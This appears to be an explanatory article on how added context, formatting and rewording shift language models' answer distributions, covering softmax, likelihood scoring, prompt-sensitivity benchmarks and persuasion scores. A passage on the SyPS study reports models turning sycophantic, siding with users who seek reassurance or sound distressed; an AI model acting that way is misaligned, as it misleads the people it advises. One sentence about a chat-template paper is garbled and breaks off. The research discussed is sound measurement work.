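# How strongly context changes the answers of pretrained and instruction-tuned language models

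## Pretrained models, instruction-tuned models and their answer distributions

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. To ask the model a question, researchers give it the question as text and read the answer from these probabilities. The probabilities depend on all the text before the answer, so text placed before the question, called a prefix, can change the answer even when the prefix is false or unrelated to the question. How much the answer changes depends partly on how the model was trained.

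A pretrained model, or base model, has learned only to predict the next piece of text. An instruction-tuned model is a pretrained model trained further on instructions and responses, and often then on human preferences. Many papers call it an instruct or chat model. Developers often release both versions, as Meta did with Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so researchers can ask a model the same question before and after the extra training.

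### From text to probabilities

The pieces of text are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. Most common English words are single tokens, but words in other languages are more often split. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

The network computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of predicting the word after "So long and thanks for", with the vocabulary reduced to four candidates. The logits are 1.2 for *all*, 0.9 for *the*, 0.1 for *your* and −0.5 for *that*, which give probabilities of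 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a token can lose probability even when its own logit doesn't change. In this example, raising the logit of *the* from 0.9 to 1.9 lowers the probability of *all* from 0.44 to 0.28. A prefix can likewise make the right answer less probable by raising the logits of other tokens. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) therefore track the right answer's logit and its probability separately in *The Intrusion Pathway*, a study of how irrelevant text lowers accuracy.

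Now take the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is". A model might give these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Next token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| Munich | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| anything else | 0.15 | −1.90 |

This is an answer distribution: the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers to a question, given everything that precedes them.

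The last column gives natural logarithms of probabilities, measured in nats. A change of one nat multiplies or divides a probability by *e*. If some prefix cut the probability of Berlin from 0.80 to 0.40, its log probability would fall by 0.69 nats. If the same prefix raised Munich from 0.05 to 0.10, Munich's log probability would rise by 0.69 nats, even though the change is only five percentage points rather than forty. Because nats measure ratios, they show changes among unlikely answers that are hard to see in percentages. Logarithms also turn the probability of a string of tokens, which is a product with one factor per token, into a sum.

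### What each stage of training optimises

Pretraining uses an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. At every position the model computes a distribution over the next token, and the loss is the negative log-probability of the token that comes next. With the distribution above, the loss is 0.22 nats if the text continues with "Berlin" and 3.00 nats if it continues with "Munich". Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss.

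Pretraining treats a question, an advertisement and a stray remark about computers alike as preceding text, and the network can use any of it to lower the loss. Pretraining also doesn't reward answering questions as such. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a failure in which an early GPT model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity. This is not an absurd continuation, since many documents consist of lists of similar tasks.

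Supervised instruction tuning is meant to fix this. Developers continue training the pretrained model on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions, each paired with a suitable response. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the loss function stays the same. The data changes, and the loss now leaves out the tokens of the instruction, so the model learns to produce responses without learning to predict users' questions. Lambert suggests an exercise with a model of about a billion parameters. Before the first update, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces garbled role labels. After a few hundred updates, it responds to the same prompts with short answers that stop where they should.

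Preference training usually comes next. People, or another model, compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then either fit a reward model to these choices and use reinforcement learning to raise the scores it gives the language model's responses, or train the language model on the pairs directly. The feedback applies to whole responses and includes examples of what to avoid. Many developers add a round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems.

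These later stages change what the probabilities mean. After pretraining, a probability of 0.80 for Berlin is roughly an estimate of how often Berlin would come next in similar text. After preference training, it is only the chance that the model will produce Berlin at this point, and training has made outputs that earned a high reward more likely. Developers commonly limit this change by penalising differences from a saved copy of the model, but the probabilities are still less closely related to frequencies in text than they were after pretraining.

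Researchers disagree about how deeply later training changes a pretrained model. The paper *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* proposed that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that the later stages mostly teach it a format. Lambert agrees that the base model determines most of the potential, but rejects the idea that later training is superficial, because reinforcement learning can also improve reasoning and takes a growing share of the computing budget. That share was about 5 per cent for DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model. The dispute hardly matters for a fact as common as the capital of Germany. Both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned version of a model will have learned it in pretraining, so if a prefix shifts one version's answers more than the other's, a difference in knowledge is unlikely to be the reason.

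### One question as each model receives it

A pretrained model's input consists almost entirely of the text it has to continue. For example, the model receives a special token that marks the beginning of the text, followed by "The capital of Germany is", and continues from there.

An instruction-tuned model normally receives its input through a chat template, code that wraps each message in special tokens and labels it with a role. The usual roles are system (standing instructions from the developer), user and assistant. For the question "What is the capital of Germany?", the input starts with a beginning-of-text token. The system turn follows, with an opening marker, an instruction such as "You are a helpful and knowledgeable assistant" and an end marker. The user turn has the same structure and contains the question. The input ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model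 continues the text from there, still by predicting the next token, until it produces an end marker.

The layouts differ between model families. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), a paper on filtering machine-written training data, used five instruction-tuned models and had to apply *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026)

Of the five templates, those for Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and Mistral each have their own special markers, while the one for DeepSeek-7B-Chat uses the plain words "User" and "Assistant".

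In an instruction-tuned model's chat template, role markers and often a system prompt come before the question, so the question already has context before an experimenter adds a prefix. The experimenter has to choose whether to put the prefix in the system turn or the user's turn, or to drop the template and give the model plain text.

Pretrained and instruction-tuned models also respond differently to the same prompt. Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base and Tülu 3 405B, an instruction-tuned model, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, then a jumble of dates and legislation. Tülu 3 named Bush in a full sentence, added the dates of his two terms and stopped.

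### Two ways to read off an answer

In free generation, a program picks a token from the model's distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats until an end marker appears. Always taking the most probable token is called greedy decoding, and it gives the same output every time. Sampling instead picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens and a high one spreads it more evenly. In the four-word example above, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of *all* from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 10 lowers it to 0.27. The answer is then usually extracted by a program that looks for a set phrase or an option letter, so a correct answer in an unexpected format can count as wrong. Each sample gives only one answer, so estimating the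 answer distribution requires drawing many samples and counting the answers.

Likelihood scoring skips the writing. The evaluator lists the possible answers, computes how probable the model finds each one after the question, and takes the most probable as the model's answer. For an answer of several tokens the score is a sum:

log P(answer | question) = log P(token 1 | question) + log P(token 2 | question, token 1) + …

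Suppose a model is asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* and gives "Charles" a probability of 0.60 and then "Darwin" 0.90. The answer's score is the sum of the log probabilities, −0.51 − 0.11 = −0.62 nats. Each extra token adds a negative term, so longer options such as "Alfred Russel Wallace" tend to score lower. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of advanced mathematics questions with three options each, therefore reports scores normalised for length.

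The scores can also be converted into a distribution over the listed options. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) averages the log-probabilities of each option's tokens and applies a softmax across the options. With the invented numbers above, this gives 0.94 for Berlin and 0.06 for Munich. It excludes the 0.15 that belonged to everything else, because the evaluator did not list it. The result therefore differs from the distribution over the whole vocabulary, even for the same model and prompt.

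Evaluators can score the full text of an option or only its letter, and they can also leave out the wrong options. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) compares free generation and multiple choice with a third variant that records only the log-probability of the correct answer. All such scoring needs the model's probabilities, so evaluators can only use free generation when a company withholds them.

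According to Lambert, likelihood scoring is more common for pretrained models, which lack a question-and-answer format, while generation is standard after instruction tuning. An instruction-tuned model may open with "The capital of Germany is" before it gets to Berlin, so Berlin can have a low probability as the first token even if the model would go on to answer correctly.

### Kinds of prefix

Kukreja and colleagues sort prefixes into five classes and illustrate them all on "The capital of Germany is":

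| What the prefix does | Example | Term |
|---|---|---|
| States the answer | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | golden context |
| States a wrong answer | The capital of Germany is Munich. | false prefix |
| States a truth about another country | The capital of France is Paris. | unhelpful prefix |
| States a truth on another topic | Computers are useful. | irrelevant prefix |
| Adds a random word | Calculator. | irrelevant prefix |

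An irrelevant prefix carries no evidence about the answer. "Unhelpful" prefixes include irrelevant ones and true statements about another entity, none of which contain the answer. The term can be slightly misleading, because the sentence about France shows that the blank calls for the name of a city, and so demonstrates the task.

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, object to the loose use of "irrelevant" in earlier research, where it often meant any text without the information needed for the answer. By that definition, "Messi is a football player", "Japan is in Asia" and "Greece is in Asia" are all irrelevant to the question of which continent Greece is on. But the second sentence mentions a wrong answer while stating something true, and the third asserts the wrong answer. The objection is a good one, and it explains why a result for "irrelevant context" means little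 without the actual sentences used.

A statement's class also depends on the question. Niu and colleagues put "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" before a question about the colour of mangoes, where it is irrelevant. Before the question about Germany, it would be a truth about another country. Kukreja and colleagues use "counterfactual" for a wrong answer to the question itself, which is what the table calls a false prefix. Niu and colleagues use the word for a false statement about something else, such as one about green bananas before the question about mangoes, which is not a false prefix in the table's sense.

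An adversarial prefix is one that somebody has chosen, or found by automated search, because it pushes a model towards a particular wrong or unwanted output. It may be a false statement, an instruction or a string of gibberish, so the term covers more than one of the table's categories.

### Adding a prefix and rewording the prompt

To measure the effect of a prefix, Kukreja and colleagues run the same model on the question with and without the prefix and score the same token each time, so any difference comes from the added text. Rewording changes the question itself, for example from "The capital of Germany is" to "Germany's capital city is". Free generation is known to be sensitive to such changes, and *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) gives this as a reason for checking generated answers against likelihood scores.

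If two prompts mean the same thing, their answer distributions should be the same. If a prefix is added, the ideal change depends on what the prefix contains. The sentence about computers should not change the probability of Berlin, and the sentence that names Berlin should raise it. There is no agreement on how much the sentence about Munich should change the distribution, because a system that answers from supplied documents is supposed to follow them, but this also makes it likely to accept false statements.

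The two changes are easy to mix up. A researcher who gives a pretrained model "The capital of Germany is" and its instruction-tuned version "What is the capital of Germany?" has reworded the prompt before adding any prefix.

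## Why the effect of context is measured

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) made an early measurement of how a one-word prefix changes the answers of BERT, a pretrained model that fills in a hidden word instead of continuing a text. The larger version of BERT completed "Birds can ___" with "fly", but completed "Talk? Birds can ___" with "talk". They called the added word a misprime, after priming experiments in psychology, in which a first stimulus such as "dog" influences people's response to a second.

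They took their sentences from LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank facts, and kept only those that BERT completed correctly, so precision started at 100 per cent. Then they added four kinds of misprime. The table shows the fall in precision, in percentage points, for two of their sets of facts.

| Prefix to "Munich is located in ___" | How they chose it | 386 birthplaces | 7,034 Wikidata facts |
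|---|---|---|---|
| Dinosaurs? | at random | 11.7 | 22.1 |
| Somalia? | right answer to a similar question | 44.7 | 48.3 |
| Prussia? | one of BERT's own likeliest wrong answers | 99.5 | 59.9 |
| Prussia? and 20 neutral sentences | the same, but further from the blank | 98.4 | 41.2 |

Every answer was correct at the start, so any disturbance could only lower the score. This may account for part of the drop caused by random words, but it can't explain why a tempting wrong answer lowered the score so much more than "Dinosaurs?" did on the same facts.

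*Sorting through the noise* (Pandia and Ettinger, 2021) tested whether models can retain a fact the text has just given. The basic item reads "Sebastian lives in France. The capital of Sebastian's country is", and all eight models, versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, ranked Paris above the other capitals offered. The researchers then added up to three distractors, some related to the question ("Rowan lives in Indonesia") and others unrelated ("Rowan drives a car").

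Across 40,928 items, a single related distractor sharply reduced both accuracy and the probability of the right word. More of them had little further effect, though a couple of models recovered some accuracy. Unrelated distractors left accuracy high, but each one lowered the right word's probability a little more. When the related distractor came before the person in question, the sudden drop disappeared for every model except the smallest GPT-2. Pandia and Ettinger concluded that the models picked out relevant words largely by similarity and position.

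### Formats and wordings

Meanwhile, people who ran benchmarks noticed that scores could change even when the content of the prompt did not. In June 2023 the researcher Armen Aghajanyan posted on Twitter that an internal model had gained 6 to 10 points on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, when he and a colleague labelled the options "(A)" instead of "A". He argued that a proper evaluation has to average over all the prompts that describe a task.

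Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, cite that post as anecdotal evidence and set out to measure the effect. They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats for a prompt by varying its separators, spacing, capitalization and option numbering, but not its words. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they sampled ten formats and calculated the spread, the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest they report for LLaMA-2-13B was 76. In a task that asks for the type of stereotype in a passage, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 per cent.

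The spread between the best and worst formats can only grow as more formats are tested. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from ten formats to twenty would increase it by at least five points for about 17 per cent of tasks, so a spread is hard to interpret without knowing how many formats were tested. Testing hundreds of formats in full takes a lot of compute. Their tool, FormatSpread, therefore uses half of its evaluations to search for the best format and half to search for the worst, and tests the most promising formats in each search on more examples. With 320 formats per task, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

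There seems to be no easy way to find a good format. The researchers took sequences of three formats, each differing from the last by one small edit, and checked whether accuracy kept rising or kept falling along the sequence. This happened about a third of the time, as it would if the order were random.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, in *State of What Art?*, varied the wording of instructions. GPT-3.5 wrote paraphrases and a person removed the faulty ones, leaving about 175 to 240 for each of 25 tasks. The researchers added human-written paraphrases for another 14 tasks and tested 20 models on some 6.5 million combinations of model, wording and example. Very small edits had large effects, which differed between models. In a task where the model must give a word without a certain letter, changing "excludes" to "lacks" raised the accuracy of Flan-T5-XL from 19 to 81 per cent and lowered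 that of the smaller Flan-T5-large from 54 to 12. The researchers chose these extreme cases as illustrations, but the choice of test examples can't explain differences this large.

Formatting and wording can also interact. For *DOVE*, a public dataset of 250 million model predictions, Habba, Arviv and colleagues varied five things together: the numbering of the answer options, the separator between them, their order, the wording of the instruction, and whether worked examples come first. The combinations give more than 6,500 versions of each of 7,800 questions. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, the model OLMo's accuracy ranged from 1 to 99 per cent depending on the prompt.

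That range probably doesn't measure how much OLMo understands. Some versions always put the correct option first, so a model that picked the first option every time would score 100 per cent on those and very badly on others. Worked examples made scores more stable, but accuracy still varied by more than 20 points in the domains that Habba and colleagues plot. They also found some questions that a model got right in every version, and others that it always got wrong.

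Larger models still have this problem. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on prompts changed in ways that leave the right answer the same, such as adding typing errors or extra punctuation at the ends. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful change to individual words or characters lowered scores by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 9.3 for GPT-5, and between 7 and 9.5 for the open-weight models.

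Paraphrases did much less harm in this study: 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and about one point or less for the open-weight models, though 5.7 for GPT-5. This does not necessarily contradict Mizrahi and colleagues, who reworded the instruction for a whole task, whereas Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o reword each question. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model's paraphrase may make a question easier by putting it into more standard language.

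### What a single prompt hides

A benchmark score usually comes from one prompt, although many others would have been equally suitable, and researchers normally don't report how much the score varies across them. In two studies, the benchmarks' original prompts also tended to score above average. In *DOVE*, Mistral scored more than one standard deviation above its own average with the original prompts in 35 of 57 MMLU subjects. Mizrahi and colleagues found that, for four OpenAI models, the benchmark's own instruction gave a higher score than the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5 per cent of cases. Published scores may therefore somewhat overstate how well a model performs for users who write their own prompts.

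Comparisons between models often don't hold when the prompt changes, because the change doesn't affect every model equally. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14 per cent chance that the other model led by at least two points in a different format. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

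Mizrahi and colleagues ranked the models separately for each wording and measured the agreement between the rankings using Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and approaches 0 as they lose any resemblance. It was between 0.27 and 0.54 for ten simple language tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 for fifteen harder ones. On one of the harder tasks, the model T0pp came first with one wording and ninth with another, although the researchers chose that pair of wordings because its rankings agreed least. *Brittlebench* found the same weakness in newer models, with a single kind of change altering their ranking in 63 per cent of cases.

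The right score depends on how it will be used. A company that builds a product around a fixed prompt can search for the best wording, so it needs the model's maximum score, while someone who expects users to write their own prompts needs the average. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B reached 74 per cent with its best instruction and averaged 17 per cent across all instructions.

Accuracy also misses changes that don't alter the top answer. BERT gives "dog" a log-probability of −0.1 in "A beagle is a type of ___". After the misprime "Pigeon?", "dog" falls to −1.3 and "pigeon" is at −1.4. Accuracy doesn't change because "dog" is still the top answer, but its probability has fallen from about 0.90 to 0.27. A model that sampled its answers from this distribution would be wrong most of the time. Pandia and Ettinger's unrelated distractors had a similar effect, lowering the probability of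 the right word while the models still preferred it to its rivals. Researchers have to measure how far the answer distribution moves to detect these effects.

Safety evaluations have the same problem, since their questions also have to be worded in some particular way. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) tested nine open-weight models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or approve of what they have done. The test items were requests for personal advice, statements built on unsupported assumptions, and posts from a forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model received every item in eight versions. One version was neutral, and another ended with an instruction to judge independently. The other six began with a line in which the user, for example, sounded confident, hesitant or distressed, or asked for reassurance.

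Requests for reassurance and signs of distress often made the models more sycophantic, while the instruction to judge independently tended to make them less so. A model's rate of sycophancy with the neutral prompt did not predict how much its verdicts would change. Some models sided with the user in almost every version of the prompt, while others seemed moderately sycophantic with the neutral prompt but changed their verdict from version to version. An evaluation with only one prompt would miss these changes.

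A weakness of the sensitivity score in *SyPS* is that a model gets a worse score for becoming less sycophantic at the user's request than for ignoring the request. This is because the score counts how often the verdict differs between any two versions of an item, including the version that asks for independent judgement. The labelling also adds some noise for the open-ended advice questions, since the GPT-4-based judge agreed with human annotators on 86 per cent of a sample.

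### How much sensitivity is right

A pretrained model should probably change its predictions in response to a prefix, even a false or irrelevant one. Its task is to predict how a document continues, and the beginning of a document is evidence about what kind of document it is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two kinds of text. Careful texts give the right capital of Germany 95 per cent of the time and careless ones 40 per cent. Nine texts in ten are careful. Before it has seen any prefix, a perfect predictor would give the right answer a probability of

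0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895.

Now the text opens with a false statement that is ten times as likely to appear in a careless text as in a careful one. By Bayes' rule, the predictor multiplies each prior probability by the relative likelihood of the statement. This gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for careful and 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 for careless. Dividing both by their sum, 1.9, turns them into probabilities of 0.474 and 0.526. The new prediction is

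0.474 × 0.95 + 0.526 × 0.40 ≈ 0.66.

The log probability of the right answer has fallen by 0.30 nats, but the predictor has made no mistake. If it had kept the probability at 0.895, it would have predicted such documents less well. Real texts would probably lower the probability further, because an author who has just called Munich the capital is likely to do so again.

The same reasoning applies to irrelevant prefixes. If "Computers are useful" is equally common in both kinds of text, the prediction stays at 0.895. But if a stray "Calculator." is twice as common in careless texts, the prediction falls to 0.85. So a prefix that is irrelevant to Germany can still be evidence about the author.

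Kassner and Schütze suspect something similar, that BERT matches the current context against similar sentences from its training text, and they count this as a failing. On the Bayesian account, this is partly what pretraining trains a model to do. Some of the drop from 100 per cent could therefore be sound prediction, since a writer who opens with "Talk?" may well be about to say something about talking.

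The true proportions for a real training corpus are unknown, so nobody can say exactly how far context should move a real model's answers. But this account doesn't explain every effect of context. In the example, the right answer would still have a probability of 0.40 even with overwhelming evidence of a careless author. The stereotype task of Sclar and colleagues has four possible answers, so blind guessing would score 25 per cent, yet accuracy with the colons in place was only 4.3 per cent. Doubts about the author's care might move a model towards guessing, but they don't explain a score so far below chance.

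The opposing view is that context should not change the answer when the user still wants the same thing. Someone who types a stray word before asking for the capital of Germany still wants "Berlin". Kassner and Schütze write that a human would ignore such a "misprime" and stick to what she knows. Pandia and Ettinger expect a system that has understood the text to keep preferring the right word, and Habba and colleagues write that performance should ideally not vary between prompts with the same intent. Huang and colleagues allow a model to change its tone for a distressed user but want its judgement to stay the same.

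Developers train instruction-tuned models to answer the user, so this standard suits them better than it suits pretrained models. If that training fully worked, irrelevant text would change an instruction-tuned model's answers less than it changes those of its pretrained version.

The comparison with people is an assumption, because Kassner and Schütze did not test any human subjects. The priming experiments that inspired their work show that people do react to stray words. Pandia and Ettinger mention studies in which irrelevant parts of a sentence interfere with human reading in a comparable way.

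Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, compared people and models directly, though they changed the instructions instead of adding prefixes. They gave the same versions of an instruction to paid annotators and five instruction-tuned models. The task was either to rate how offensive a text is or to name the emotion in it, and people disagree about both even when the instructions are identical. For each text and version, they collected 100 answers from each model and answers from ten people, none of whom saw more than one version of a task. They then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how much the answers to each version differed from those to the basic one.

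The models' answers depended much more than people's on which change the researchers had made. The standard deviation of the divergence between versions was 0.14 for models and 0.03 for people. The average divergence was higher for people (0.32) than for models (0.22), but it is less informative because most of the human figure is probably noise from comparing one group of ten with another. Even a trivial change of conjunction in the list of labels produced a human divergence of 0.31 or 0.32, and statistical tests found no significant effect of that change.

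In the same tests, 8 of the 18 changed instructions significantly affected the human annotators' answers. Changing the set of labels affected people and models alike. Li and colleagues found that typing errors and reversing the order of the labels affected people less than models, but reversing the order still significantly changed people's answers about offensiveness.

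## Measures of how far a prefix moves an answer

The simplest measure of a prefix's effect compares a single token's log-probability with and without the prefix. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, define the shift as

log P(token | prefix, question) − log P(token | question)

Suppose a prefix to "The capital of Germany is" raises the probability of Munich from 0.001 to 0.05. The shift is ln(0.05/0.001), or 3.9 nats. If all the other tokens lose probability in proportion, Berlin falls only from 0.80 to 0.76 and remains the top answer. Niu and colleagues found shifts of similar size. The tokens they took from distracting prefixes typically had probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001 without the prefix, and the prefix could multiply these by 10 to 100, a shift of 2.3 to 4.6 nats.

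Log-probabilities are much less sensitive when the probability is close to 1. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of competing objectives in Llama-2, gives the example of a token that goes from 99 to 99.9999 per cent. Its log-probability rises by only 0.01 nats, although its logit has to rise by 9.22 if the other logits stay the same. The study therefore uses log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which also rise by 9.22. A prefix that lowered the probability of a right answer from 99.9999 to 99 per cent would likewise barely change its log-probability.

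Other papers compare logits directly, including *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026). A token's log-probability is its logit minus log *Z*, where *Z* is the sum that softmax divides by. So the log-probability shift equals the logit shift minus the change in log *Z*.

In the largest model that Kukreja and colleagues tested, true statements on a related topic raised the right token's logit by an average of 3.34 and the distractor's by 3.90. A token's logit can rise without the token becoming more probable. The difference between the two increases is easier to interpret because log *Z* cancels out. It is about −0.55, so the right answer's odds against the distractor fell by just over 40 per cent.

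Logits are also hard to compare across models. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, also examines probabilities because different models often have different absolute logit scales. A logit shift of 2 may therefore mean something different in a pretrained model than in its instruction-tuned version.

For whole sentences, Liu and Chu average the log-probability shift over the tokens to correct for length. They call the shift "entrainment" for a sentence that appeared in the prefix and "distraction" for any other response. The name "distraction" is a little confusing, since the value is positive when the prefix makes the right answer more probable.

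This average is an imperfect measure of what a model would write, because the model scores each token after reading the earlier tokens of the same sentence. Once it has received "Paris is part of", it can predict the next word by copying from the prefix, even if it would have been unlikely to start the sentence by itself.

### Persuasion and susceptibility

Measuring the shift of one token requires choosing the token in advance. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, instead compare whole answer distributions. Their persuasion score for a prefix *c* and a question *q* is

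ψ(*c*, *q*) = Σ P(*a* | *c*, *q*) × log [P(*a* | *c*, *q*) / P(*a* | *q*)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers *a*. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the distribution with the prefix from a reference distribution, P(*a* | *q*). Each term contains a log-probability shift, weighted by the answer's probability after the prefix, so the score is a weighted average of shifts. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

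The notation P(*a* | *q*) suggests the model's answer to the bare question, but this isn't what the definition says. Du and colleagues start from a joint distribution over prefixes, questions and answers, and obtain the reference by averaging over the prefixes:

P(*a* | *q*) = Σ P(*c* | *q*) × P(*a* | *c*, *q*)

For example, take two equally likely prefixes and a question with only two possible answers.

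| | Berlin | Munich | Persuasion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With prefix A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 nats |
| With prefix B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.087 nats |
| Average (the reference) | 0.7 | 0.3 | |

The scores come from

A: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.226 − 0.110 = 0.116

B: 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) = −0.168 + 0.255 = 0.087

A question's susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over the prefixes. Here it is (0.116 + 0.087)/2, or about 0.102 nats. Du and colleagues show that it equals the mutual information between prefix and answer, which is the average amount by which knowing the prefix reduces uncertainty about the answer.

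The example confirms this. Entropy, the average of −log P over the answers, measures uncertainty. The average distribution (0.7, 0.3) has an entropy of 0.611 nats. The entropy is 0.325 with prefix A and 0.693 with prefix B, and their average is 0.509, which is again 0.102 less than 0.611.

This holds only for the average. The answer is more uncertain with prefix B than in the reference distribution, yet prefix B has a positive persuasion score. The score measures how different a distribution is from the reference, so a high score doesn't mean the prefix made the model more certain.

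Susceptibility is zero if every prefix leads to the same answer distribution. It can't exceed the entropy of the reference distribution, and it reaches that limit only if the prefix completely determines the answer. Susceptibility is therefore at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for a question with two possible answers, but can be much higher for one with many plausible answers.

For two equally likely prefixes, the susceptibility score equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answer distributions, which Li and colleagues used to compare models with people. *IHDec* (2026), which estimates how much each role in a conversation influences a model's output, uses this divergence rather than KL. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, whereas the KL divergence is infinite if an answer has nonzero probability under the first distribution but zero probability under the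 second.

The persuasion score is always finite when the reference is the average of the answer distributions after each prefix, because any answer that is possible after one of the prefixes also has some probability in the average. With 600 equally likely prefixes, the score can't exceed ln 600, or about 6.4 nats.

### Average prefix or bare question

The choice of reference can change the result considerably. Suppose the model in the example gives Berlin 0.9 and Munich 0.1 for the bare question. Prefix A leaves these probabilities unchanged, so its divergence from them is 0, and prefix B's is 0.511 nats. The average is 0.255 nats, two and a half times the susceptibility score.

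The gap between the two averages, 0.154 nats, is exactly the KL divergence of the average distribution (0.7, 0.3) from the bare-question distribution (0.9, 0.1). The susceptibility score therefore leaves out the prefixes' average effect on the answer and counts only the differences between their effects.

If every prefix lowered the probability of "Berlin" from 0.9 to 0.5, all the persuasion scores and the susceptibility score would still be zero. These scores therefore would not show a loss of accuracy caused by the mere presence of extra text.

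Later papers often use the bare question as the reference, even when they build on the same definition. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes the persuasion score as a comparison of the model's answers before and after it receives the context. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) measures how often models choose a feminine pronoun with and without context, and takes the KL divergence of the first result from the second.

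The bare question seems the more natural reference for studying whether a prefix disturbs an answer, but using the average keeps the score finite and links it exactly to mutual information. Persuasion scores from different papers can't be compared without checking which reference each paper used.

### Estimating the scores

Computing either score exactly would require summing over infinitely many possible prefixes and answers, so Du and colleagues sample the prefixes and shorten the answers to one token.

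They took 122 relations, such as a country's capital or a person's university, from YAGO, a database of facts. For each relation, they collected 50 real entities and used GPT-4 to generate 50 fake ones. They then used templates to make 600 prefixes per relation, six naming each entity. Some prefixes are plain statements ("The capital of Slovenia is Oz"), some add "definitely" for emphasis, and some are negated.

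Each entity has four questions. Two are open, such as "What is the capital of Slovenia?", and two are closed, or yes-or-no, questions. This gives 48,800 questions, and each needs 600 runs of the model, one per prefix, or about 29 million runs. The formal definition gives more weight to more probable prefixes, but the researchers weight all 600 equally. They use the model's next-token probabilities as the answer distribution. They tested six sizes of Pythia, a family of pretrained models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

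The susceptibility score depends heavily on the mix of prefixes. For a question about Slovenia, only six of the 600 prefixes mention Slovenia, and the other 594 are about other places. In an extreme case, the 594 might leave the model certain of the right answer, while each of the six makes it certain of a different wrong one. Each of the six would then have a persuasion score of 6.4 nats, the highest possible. But the susceptibility score would be only 0.07 nats, because it averages over all 600 prefixes and the other 594 have persuasion scores near zero.

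The answer would then look very stable, even though the model accepted every false statement about Slovenia. The same model would look highly susceptible if the sample contained only statements about Slovenia. A susceptibility score therefore depends on both the question and the set of prefixes, and Du and colleagues warn that their sample may not represent every application.

### Validity and reliability

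Du and colleagues tested whether persuasion scores measure persuasion by having Pythia-6.9B write an answer after each prefix. A program then checked whether the answer matched the prefix, the model's original answer, or neither. If the score is valid, prefixes should have higher scores when the model gave the prefix's answer than when it kept its original one.

The researchers ran a separate significance test for each relation and type of question, and corrected for the number of tests. The successful prefixes had significantly higher scores for 59 per cent of open questions but only 34 per cent of closed (yes–no) ones. This is weak support for using the score on closed questions, although a non-significant result doesn't prove that there was no difference.

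Du and colleagues suspect that the word "not" in a prefix may favour "No" as an answer, and "definitely" may favour "Yes", regardless of the rest of the prefix. The question itself mentions an entity and a possible answer, and this may also affect the model's answer.

Another likely reason is that the score doesn't show the direction of a change. Suppose the reference gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60. A prefix that raises it to 0.95 leaves the answer the same but scores 0.33 nats, while a prefix that lowers it to 0.45 reverses the answer and scores only 0.05. In this dataset the original answer to every closed question is "Yes", so prefixes that only strengthen that answer could easily make the comparison less clear.

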